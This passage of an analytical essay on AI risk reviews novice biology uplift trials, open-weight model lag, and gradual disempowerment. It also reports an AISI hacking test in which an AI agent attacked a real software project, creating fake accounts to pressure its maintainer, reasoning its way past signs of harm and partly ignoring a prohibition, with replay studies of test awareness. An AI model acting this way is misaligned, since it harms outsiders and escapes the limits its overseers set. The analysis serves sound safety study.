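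Results from computer-based tasks are quite different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of test questions, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten of the novices had no scientific training and switched between working with chatbots and working with the internet alone. The other 47 had scientific and programming backgrounds, and each typically did one task under one condition. Accuracy was about 5% without chatbots and over 17% with them. Expert scores were available for four of the sets, and novices with chatbots beat the experts on three of them. The experts could use the internet but not AI.

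Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats the phrase. The figure is an odds ratio, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so they rise faster than accuracy. Going from 5% to 17% makes people about 3.4 times as accurate. The uplift is still large and much clearer than anything in the laboratory trial, although participants knew whether they had chatbots, which may have affected how hard they tried.

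In the same study, Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with chatbots gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the safeguards. AI models judged this from what the participants had written, so the figure shows that few participants mentioned any difficulty. Chatbots may also refuse someone who asks a test question less often than someone who asks for help with an attack. The result is decent evidence that the safeguards of 2025 did not hinder these tasks, but weaker evidence that they would have failed to stop an attacker.

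### Why the tests and the laboratory disagree

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a project has five steps and an unaided novice has a 50% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is 0.5^5, or about 3.1%. If a chatbot raises the chance at every step to 60%, the chance of finishing rises to 7.8%. In a group of 77 people, about six would be expected to finish instead of two or three, and random variation could easily hide that difference. If the chatbot raises the chance to 60% on four steps but gives bad advice that lowers it to 20% on the fifth, the chance of finishing is only 2.6%, which is lower than without the chatbot.

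Using a chatbot well also takes some skill. The questions in knowledge tests are written by experts who use the right technical terms, while novices may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In the computer-based trial, chatbots working alone often scored higher than novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with chatbots never uploaded a picture of their work to ask what had gone wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests they needed to see how to do things as well as read about them.

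Many people concluded that the obstacle was tacit knowledge, the practical know-how gained by doing the work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested this for one task by reading chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the trial. Before starting the practical part, participants had to make a plan, which they could do entirely on a computer. According to the original records, 56 people with chatbots had planned correctly, but only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed. The notebooks showed that only 29 had followed a plan that could have worked, so the success rate in the practical part could be as high as 41%. The people with bad plans might have failed even with good ones, but the chatbots had often given wrong advice.

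Better chatbots should help novices more if bad advice was a large part of what held them back in the trial than if the main obstacle was a lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions. The null result from mid-2025 is therefore a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The reanalysis's conclusion about uplift is still a prediction, because it included no new laboratory work with a newer model.

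In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further and argue that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. They are SecureBio scientists with about 60 years of laboratory experience between them. That experience is relevant, but experienced people can forget how hard the basics are. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the virologists' median forecast was that 30% of novices would succeed without chatbots. This was more than four times the actual figure and further off than the forecast of either other group.

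Anthropic's records suggest that novices may not be the right people to study. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, with biological misuse as one of its seven subjects. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the report has five case studies of biology that could help with weapons, and the people involved were researchers. These cases show that some of the people who worry the company already have training, but they can't show how many people try, and Anthropic may be more likely to notice a researcher's detailed questions than a beginner's vague ones.

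Those people may also gain more from a chatbot. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university training in biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. Anthropic's report, as quoted by the local news station WDBO, says that safeguards on its 2025 models were mainly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons, because those models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user. For its current models, the company says the evidence "is no longer certain". In a post published by METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, one of the people who ran the laboratory trial asks for similar trials with teams of experts. Such trials would be harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

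### When anyone can download the model

A company's safeguards can keep people from getting help only while no comparable model is available without them. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and remove its safeguards. The developer cannot withdraw the model or see what people ask it, so there are no records like Anthropic's. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 by the nonprofit SaferAI. The model was a few months behind leading closed models on biological and hacking tasks, and it refused none of the biology tasks that could serve both good and harmful ends.

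The claim about novices can therefore also be stated as a claim about structural risk. Developers compete, and some attract users by releasing downloadable models soon after the leaders reach a new level. Even if one leading firm had perfect safeguards, an attacker would only have to wait for a comparable downloadable model. The danger depends on the length of that wait, so the lag between closed and open-weight models is evidence about it, even though the lag can be measured without studying attackers or biology.

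Raschka (2026) measures the lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. For misuse by the public, however, the release date is the right one to use, because ordinary attackers cannot get help from an unreleased model.

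Other estimates differ, partly because they measure different abilities. The research group Epoch AI collects its figures for general ability in *Open-weight models*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives an estimate for hacking and other security tasks, and the UK's AI Security Institute gives its own estimate for those tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

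| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open-weight model (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, average | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Computer security | 4 to 7 months |
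| Barry, October 2026 | Computer security | 6 to 7 months |

None of these figures is specific to biology, and models with the same test scores may not give a novice the same uplift, for the same reasons that knowledge tests were a poor guide to laboratory work. Scores on published tests may also overstate how close open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public, but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The gap also shows no clear trend. Epoch AI's average for general ability was slightly longer in 2026 than in 2025, while AISI's figure for computer security had fallen from an earlier range of 6 to 10 months.

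The invented example shows how much such a lag helps. Suppose a closed model that can triple a novice's chances comes out on 1 January with perfect safeguards, and nothing stops people from using an equivalent open-weight model once it is released. Without safeguards, the uplift would add 0.2 expected successes over a full year. The safeguards prevent about 0.05 expected successes if the open-weight model arrives after 93 days, about 0.10 if it arrives after 177 days, and all 0.2 if it doesn't arrive that year. The delay helps more if governments use it to improve defences that work whichever model an attacker has.

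Raschka's figures also allow a rough version of the one-agent test. If Kimi's developer had kept its model closed, attackers could still have downloaded Amazon's, which was 177 days behind. On this measure, keeping Kimi closed would have lengthened the lag by at most 84 days, and by less if another Chinese model was close behind. In the invented example, 84 days account for about 0.05 expected successes, or a quarter of the year's uplift.

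A short lag between closed and open-weight models also makes trials less useful for deciding what to release. The laboratory trial's last session was on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published their results 180 days later. With a lag of around three months, open-weight models with similar general ability were probably available before the public learned what the closed models could do. The METR post proposes running large trials about twice a year and tightening safeguards if the results are bad. The post acknowledges that this works only for releases that a company can at least partly reverse, which rules out downloadable models.

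Describing the risk as structural also changes what a trial should compare. Before releasing its model Beam, the company Reflection ran a small trial in which novices wrote plans with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, an older open-weight model (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The trial was meant to estimate marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what people can already download. Reflection says that the result was not statistically significant, that one outlier affected it, and that it can conclude only that neither model gives novices material help. Even that conclusion is too strong for such a small trial. Comparing two models can show that one is no more helpful than the other, but both might still be more helpful than the internet.

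It is sensible for a single developer to measure marginal risk, but the measure can mislead if every developer relies on it. Suppose each new open-weight model helps novices 10% more than the one before. A small trial would not detect the difference, so every developer could truthfully report that it had found no added danger. After ten releases, novices would be getting about 2.6 times as much help as at the start (1.1^10). Someone has to keep comparing new models with the internet alone to notice this, but no developer needs that comparison to justify its own release.

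A defender of the misuse description can reply that this needs no new category. Access was already one of the factors, and a competent analyst would ask where else an attacker could get a similar model. Anderljung and Hazell's stages of misuse, for example, start with who can get hold of a capability. On this view, the lag is an input to the access factor, and anyone who left it out did the misuse analysis badly.

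The reply is right about the size of the risk, since both descriptions lead to the same calculation. They are more likely to lead to different ideas about what would change the access factor. Someone thinking about misuse may try to improve one company's filters and assume that other developers won't change what they do. Someone thinking about structure will ask why those developers keep releasing comparable models, and whether a rule for all developers would work better.

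The lag alone cannot settle that question, because several explanations would each make a short lag fairly likely. Competition may push developers to release whatever they have, and the trailing developers may also be copying the leaders. According to WDBO, Anthropic's report describes "an industrial-scale, covert campaign" to extract a model's capabilities and reproduce them in another model. If copying keeps the lag short, a leading company could lengthen it by guarding its models better, and the risk would be less structural than it looks. It would help to know how the trailing developers trained their models, and whether the lag grew after the leaders made copying harder.

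## An AI agent under test attacks a real software project, 2026

A test for misuse can itself lead to an attack that nobody ordered. To learn how much a model could help a criminal, testers often have to switch off its safeguards, which is why Hong and colleagues ran their laboratory trial without filters. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of several models in this way. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, attacked people who had nothing to do with the test.

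### What Mythos 5 did

AISI set the models a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a hacker has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, which was then standard in its hacking tests, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its widely released models were off. Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that nobody had told the models to stay off the internet.

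In the most serious run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people use. It proposed a harmful change to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, the person who decides which changes go in. The maintainer, a real developer with no connection to the exercise, refused the change.

UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. AISI had run the exercise 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent acted against real people or organisations without permission. Nine of the 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, and the other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI has found no real-world harm.

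### Replaying the attack

AISI published its study of the model's behaviour in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), with details in a technical report by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. An agent that works for many hours periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, edited it, and let the model continue. Another AI system simulated the responses to the model's actions, so nothing reached the real internet.

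The edits inserted as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. In separate copies of the same situation, the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. With about four additions, it began to answer more than half the time that the attack would do harm and was out of bounds. Its behaviour when it resumed the task did not change, and it continued the attack in every run even with all 16 additions.

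Järviniemi and colleagues then explicitly told Mythos 5 not to attack, and it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. They are right to find this concerning, but the instruction worked in the other 22. It changed the model's behaviour far more than 16 pieces of information about whom an attack would hurt.

Five other models, two of them from OpenAI, also often attacked in situations where their answers to the researchers' question stated that an attack would harm a real person. The gap between the models' answers and their behavior depends partly on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

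Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer was a character invented for the exercise. Its most common argument was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human developers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file, so one is about equally likely to be there whether the maintainer is real or invented (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 bad arguments of this sort, all of which favoured the conclusion that would let the model continue. They call this motivated reasoning. Less capable Anthropic models made such arguments less often, so a lack of ability does not explain it.

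### How newer models behaved

The researchers built 100 simulated exercises and ran eight models through them to see whether the behaviour was specific to one exercise. In each simulation, the model had a permitted target and a history of failed attempts to reach it.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
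| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

The two zeros in the table have different causes. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because it judged an attack to be wrong. GPT-5.5 mostly saw no workable way to attack, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone ahead. Among OpenAI's models, the newer ones attacked more.

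Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less, but they also much more often raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs. AISI therefore cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

Suppose that Mythos 5.1 never attacks when it notices the test, and otherwise attacks in 60% of runs, as Mythos 5 did. For test awareness alone to explain its overall rate of 0.3%, it would have to notice the test in 99.5% of runs, since 60% of the remaining 0.5% is 0.3%. If it noticed less often, something else would have to explain part of the improvement. Nobody can simply count how often a model notices, because it may notice without writing that down.

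### Whether the model was misaligned

Whether this counts as misalignment depends on what Mythos 5 knew. If it had believed the maintainer was part of the exercise, the attack would have been a mistake, not misalignment, in Google DeepMind's terms.

Anthropic had already revised its interpretation of similar incidents. On 30 July, it disclosed three cases in its own tests in which models had broken into real systems after a configuration error left them connected to the internet. It called these closer to operational failures because the models had regularly described the internet as a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and conceded that it should not have inferred Claude's beliefs from Claude's statements about them.

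Three observations had changed Anthropic's view. In replays of another incident involving Mythos 5, clearer signs that the internet was real hardly affected what the model did, although it stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same computer output without the preceding work were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic also found weak evidence in the model's internal activity that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state. This last result concerns a different incident and is the least certain of the three.

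*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, about a letter the company sent to Congress. The letter described the company's incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", an explanation Anthropic later withdrew. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, agreed that the company could have handled this better. A lawmaker who accepted the letter's explanation would have had reason to ask for better-sealed test environments, but little reason to ask about training.

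A model that uses bad arguments whenever good ones would make it stop is hard to classify under Google DeepMind's distinction between misalignment and mistakes. In some runs the model raised the possibility of hurting real people before going ahead, so it was not simply ignorant, though it may not have concluded that it would hurt them. Anthropic's word, "reckless", fits better than "mistaken". As with misalignment, telling such a model more facts does not reliably stop it.

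### Whether the testers were at fault

The attack also needed an open internet connection, which AISI had provided. The institute admitted in August that its choices had "[t]o some degree" enabled the behaviour, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). To judge this reading, an investigator would study what the models had permission to do, who approved the internet access, which alarms were running, and how long the agents had been active before anyone noticed, and would learn little more from replaying the model.

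AISI's response fits this reading. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the institute is adding real-time monitoring and finer controls on network access, and has searched about 40,000 past test records for similar behaviour. These measures would help even if every future model were as prone to attacking real projects as Mythos 5.

Two comparisons help to separate the testers' part from the model's. In the original exercise, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, while the other models did so in 1 of 79, or about 1%. The exercise was the same, so most of that difference probably comes from the models. In the replays, which all used the same model, the rate of attack fell from 100% to 12% when the researchers added the prohibition, so clearer limits would probably have prevented many of that model's attacks.

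The first two readings are therefore compatible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) accepts both, attributing the incidents to a failure of operational security as well as to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The attack was not structural by the one-agent test, because AISI could have prevented it by cutting off the agent's internet access, and a better-behaved model would probably not have attempted it.

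### Whether everyone was in a hurry

A structural perspective can still add to the explanation, as it did with Uber's test car. Perhaps testers and developers were under such pressure to test and release quickly that unsafe tests became likely. Evidence for this would include AISI's schedules and budgets, the time it had with each model, and any staff requests for tighter containment. Järviniemi and colleagues did not look for such evidence because they deliberately confined their investigation to alignment, which limited what they could find. They acknowledged that other work at AISI dealt with security.

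Anthropic had deployed Mythos 5 in June, so AISI was not rushing to finish before that model's release. AISI also allowed internet access as standard practice, which suggests a settled policy more than a shortcut taken in a busy week. Neither fact rules out haste, since an organisation with too little time may keep a convenient policy for longer than it should.

Comparisons between developers are harder to interpret. OpenAI, Meta and Google all had incidents in 2026 in which models attacked or broke into real systems. Shared competitive pressure would make such a cluster likely, but so would the fact that several companies' models became good at hacking at about the same time. Shared suppliers also matter, since one outside partner had built the exercises behind all four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September.

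The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how thoroughly it searches, so a company that searches less may look safer. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records, leaving out some it should have included. It found a fourth incident in August and then widened the search to about 481 million records, but found nothing else as severe. A fair comparison would divide each developer's incidents by the number of tests it had searched, then check whether developers that spent more time on containment did better.

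Anthropic concluded from its incidents that the industry needs a "coordinated, verifiable approach" to pacing AI development, so that safety research can keep up. This is a remedy for a structural problem, supported by evidence of misalignment. The evidence is relevant because a developer that cannot find such behaviour before release has a reason to want more time. But it does not show that the developer needs its rivals to slow down too, which depends on what those rivals would do if it slowed down alone.

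### Judging the model alone

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan includes a claim about evidence that this incident can test. Shah and colleagues hold that one can judge misalignment from the model alone, while the other risks require looking at how people deploy it. This is plausible because misuse depends on who the users are and structural risk depends on what other people and organisations do, whereas a model keeps the same aims wherever it is deployed.

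The replays partly support the claim. AISI reproduced the attack without the real internet or the real maintainer, and different models behaved differently in the same situation, so something about Mythos 5 itself made it more likely to attack.

But the results also varied greatly with the situation. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of AISI's simulated runs. In Anthropic's reconstruction of its own Mythos 5 incident, the same model committed a severely harmful action roughly 30% of the time. The two tests use different methods and count different actions, so neither figure is the model's general rate of misbehaviour. Measuring a general tendency to misbehave requires choosing a range of situations to test.

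Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of behaviour this severe, because the company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It did not learn that this combination mattered until such an exercise occurred by mistake. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* says that finding out whether models will misbehave is significantly harder than measuring what they can do.

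Studying the model alone also does not show whether an attack was permitted. A security firm might use an agent to attack a company that has agreed to it, and a record of the agent's actions could look much like a record of a crime. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it, because the company had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Whether an action goes against the developer's intent depends on what people have allowed in contracts and instructions.

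Shah and colleagues could reply that simulated situations still test the model and do not require watching a real deployment. A good enough set of simulations would be sufficient in principle, but models are getting better at noticing them. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of AISI's simulated runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so the researchers left it out of their main replay analysis. The claim that misalignment is a property of the model is right, but finding it requires knowing a good deal about where people will use the model.

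### How much one incident bears on existential risk

Rose Hadshar had no comparable case to discuss in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), which covers the worry that AI systems with the wrong aims will try to gain power over people. Hadshar found strong empirical evidence that systems exploit badly specified goals, and strong conceptual arguments that misaligned systems would seek power, but there were no public examples of AI systems that had done so. Hadshar concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that the existential risk was large or that there was none.

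The AISI incident partly fills that gap. An agent deceived a person to try to get access that nobody had offered it. People who accept the conceptual arguments that access and resources are useful for almost any goal will see this as an early example of power-seeking. However, Mythos 5 was still trying to finish the exercise it had been set. Järviniemi and colleagues think its motives probably concerned the task, though they say this is difficult to analyse. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight in its own incidents.

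An example with invented numbers shows how much such an incident should change someone's estimate of the risk. Suppose a person gives a 10% probability to misaligned AI being a large existential risk. They think an incident like this one had a 90% chance of happening by late 2026 if the risk is large, and a 60% chance if it is small, since even fairly safe models may misbehave when somebody removes their safeguards and asks them to hack. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so their estimate should rise from 10% to about 14%. Further incidents of the same kind should raise it less, because they already know that current models can behave this way. An agent that kept gathering access after finishing its task, or hid its actions from its developer, would be much stronger evidence of a large risk.

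Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who work at METR, assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their best guess, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was that the claim is correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from the company's internal report, and examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

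If the risk is low because capabilities are limited, the AISI incident should hardly change anyone's estimate of the danger from the models of July 2026, since the case for low risk never depended on those models behaving well. It should make people more worried about later models, unless training improves faster than capabilities do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. A second review in November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again judged catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

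### Contrived tests and ordinary use

These results arguably reveal little about how AI systems normally behave. The models were told to hack, their safeguards were off, and the permitted route did not work. AISI's later experiments were even more artificial, with edited summaries and invented responses. AISI said that the test conditions did not reflect commercial use, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack.

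Järviniemi and colleagues reply that evaluators should treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. In the original incident, Mythos 5 said it was in a simulation, but the maintainer was real. Models sometimes make the same mistake during real work. In 0.76% of its internal traffic, OpenAI found signs that its models thought they were in a simulation. So a model that behaves well only when it believes its surroundings are real will sometimes behave badly in real surroundings.

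The reply shows that the behaviour can occur outside a test, but not how often it does. The objection is strong for an ordinary user who wants help with a spreadsheet, because most of the conditions that led to the attack are missing. It is weaker for Mythos 5's actual customers. Anthropic offers the model by invitation for defensive security work, and iTnews notes that it ships without the safety classifiers built into the company's general model, Fable 5. These customers may well give it long and difficult hacking tasks, some of which will have no permitted solution.

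## The claim that people could lose control gradually, with no one at fault

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, describes how people could lose control of their future without an event like a car crash or a hacking attack, which leaves a record that an investigator can examine. In this scenario, nobody attacks anyone, no system malfunctions, and most of the decisions seem sensible to the people who make them. One co-author, David Krueger, had complained two years earlier that the word "accident" draws attention away from incentives.

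### The argument

Kulveit and his co-authors think economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because these systems need people. Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages on what they want, which gives companies a reason to make it. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate if a government treats them badly. Customs that leave people unable to support themselves tend to die out.

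AI could remove these needs one at a time. If a machine does a job better and more cheaply than a person, a company that keeps its staff will lose customers to one that does not. An army that insists on human decisions may fall behind a faster rival. So even people who foresee the loss of control have a reason to go along with it. The risk is structural by the one-agent test, because a single firm that kept its workers would change very little.

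A government funded by taxes on AI companies also has less reason to care what its citizens want, because they can no longer hurt it by withholding their work. David Duvenaud, another co-author, told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that citizens in such a country whose only income came from the state would have to become full-time activists and campaign for larger payments. He said they might eventually have to compete for resources with millions of artificial beings that seemed more deserving.

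Losing control in one area can lead to losing it in another. Companies that no longer need workers may lobby for laws that make it easier to replace them, and news and entertainment produced by AI may persuade people that this is progress. Kulveit and his co-authors think the loss of control would be permanent and could plausibly lead to extinction, because people need a large share of the world's resources to live well. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

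How far the process goes depends on how strongly the losses reinforce each other. If people first lose 5% of their influence, and each percentage point lost leads to the loss of another half point, the losses add up to 10% (5 ÷ (1 − 0.5)). If each point leads to the loss of another 0.9, the total is 50%. If it leads to the loss of a full point or more, the losses continue until people have no influence left. The argument requires strong reinforcement, and there is no agreed way to measure it.

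### Slow damage and sudden collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, had already described an existential risk that builds up slowly. Under what she calls the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. These disruptions include manipulation, misinformation, mass surveillance and job losses, which people usually discuss as social problems, separately from extinction.

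Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in a collapse that everyone would notice, whereas gradual disempowerment could continue in a rich and orderly country. If a cyberattack set off the collapse, investigators would find an attacker and might call the disaster misuse, even if the same attack would have done limited damage 20 years earlier. To support the accumulative hypothesis, they would have to show that society had been recovering more slowly from shocks of a similar size.

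Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, divides structural risks by what comes first. An antecedent structural cause is a pressure that leads to a dangerous AI system, as when competition makes a company release a model it has not tested properly. An antecedent AI system cause is one in which an AI system affects society. Kilian's example is the software that chooses what people see on social media, which many believe has made politics more polarised. The two groups follow a similar division that Kilian credits to Sam Clarke. Kilian adds deleterious feedback loops, in which technology and society each make the other more dangerous, and admits that sorting cases this way is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem".

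Gradual disempowerment is best classed as a feedback loop, which is harder to demonstrate than a one-way influence. A fall in wages after companies adopt AI would show only that AI affects wages. Evidence of a loop would also have to show that lower wages weakened workers politically, and that this led to laws or business decisions that sped up AI adoption.

### Four indicators

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides permanent disempowerment into three steps: people transfer important decisions to AI, they lose meaningful control over their lives, and they lose every realistic way of getting it back. Each step needs its own evidence. Suppose someone gives the first step a probability of 50%, the second 40% if the first happens, and the third 30% if the second happens. The probability of all three is then 6%. Evidence about the first step alone could raise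 this to 12% at most, by making that step certain.

The available statistics mostly concern the first step or the conditions for it.

| Indicator | What the claim predicts | What its denial predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | It keeps falling, fastest where AI does the most work | It may fall for older reasons, or because of AI while people keep control by other means |
| White-collar hiring | It falls in jobs that AI can do and does not recover | It falls for ordinary economic reasons and recovers, or people find new kinds of work |
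| Decisions delegated to AI | They increase, and people become less able to notice and reverse bad ones | They increase, but people can still notice and reverse bad ones |
| Governments' response to citizens | It weakens as governments rely less on taxes from work | It does not depend on where the revenue comes from |

Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). This puts 2026 on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half of all income. Another official measure of labour's share reached a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). The two measures differ, so the figures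 do not show a three-point fall in a single quarter.

A falling share of the economy does not necessarily mean falling pay for workers, who can become better off if the economy grows. *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that corporate earnings grew by 23% in the year to the third quarter, while the economy grew by 6% before adjusting for inflation. This implies that earnings were about 11.5% of GDP a year earlier (13.37 × 1.06 ÷ 1.23).

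The decline also started long before companies could replace workers with chatbots. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in a speech that labour's share of national income stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). Sunil's *US workers’ share of GDP falls to record low* (2026) names automation, globalisation and weaker unions as causes. Reuters' *US workers’ share of GDP skids to fresh record low* (2026) describes a productivity boom in which output is growing faster than wages. AI may contribute to the automation and to the boom, but a record low in 2026 was fairly likely even without it.

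If the record low had a probability of 0.9 given the claim and 0.7 without it, the likelihood ratio is about 1.3. Someone who gave the claim a 20% probability should then raise it to about 24%. It would be more informative to know whether the share has fallen faster since companies adopted AI, and whether it has fallen most in the industries that use AI most.

A large fall in labour's share of income cannot settle the disagreement between Tom Davidson and Kulveit about loss of control, because both predict it. Davidson expects wages to disappear altogether, but in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he still argues that some people would stay in control.

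Figures on white-collar hiring have similar limits. Economists can estimate how many jobs are missing by comparing the actual number with what an earlier trend would predict, but the estimate depends heavily on the trend they assume. A sector with 40 million jobs would have about 43.7 million after six years if it grew by 1.5% a year, but about 42.5 million if it grew by 1%, so half a percentage point changes the estimate by more than a million jobs. Measuring a fall in the number of white-collar jobs would not require assuming a trend, but the fall could have causes other than AI. Companies may have hired too many office workers just after the pandemic, or may be moving office jobs abroad. Comparing office jobs that AI can do with similar ones it cannot would help separate these explanations.

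People are handing decisions to AI, but that alone is little evidence that they are losing control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, distinguishes deference from disempowerment. Relying on a model's advice becomes disempowerment if, for example, it leaves someone with a distorted view of reality or value judgements that are not really their own. The study connects this to Kulveit's argument through competition. If people working with AI outperform people working alone, but their work reflects human values less well, more and more of the economy will drift away from those values.

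*The Agentic Economy* (2026) lists figures that could help if companies and agencies collected them, such as the share of AI-assisted decisions that a person reviews and how often the reviewer overrules the system. The overrule rate alone doesn't show how many mistakes reviewers catch. If they overrule 2% of decisions, the system may be wrong 2% of the time and they may catch every mistake, or it may be wrong 10% of the time and they may catch only a fifth. An agency could find out by secretly adding wrong decisions and counting how many its reviewers catch. If that share fell year after year, it would be good evidence that people were losing the ability to supervise.

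The predictions about government differ the most, at least in theory. If Kulveit and his co-authors are right, governments that depend less on taxes from work should, over time, do less of what their citizens want. Researchers could test this by comparing opinion polls with the laws that governments pass, across many countries and over several decades. Oil states offer an early test because oil revenue, like revenue from AI, lets a government rely less on taxing work. But many of those states had weak democracies before they found oil, and lobbying and inequality also affect how closely governments everywhere follow public opinion. The evidence would probably come late and be open to dispute.

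### Whether anyone would stay in control

Davidson accepts that most people could lose power in the way Kulveit describes, but he doubts that everyone would. Even if nobody earned wages, people would still own companies and property, and AI systems could invest the income for them. If AI systems earned money of their own, governments could tax it. He expects a small, very rich elite to remain in charge, which would be bad for almost everyone. He guesses that scenarios in which all people lose power, even though AI does what it should, are a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

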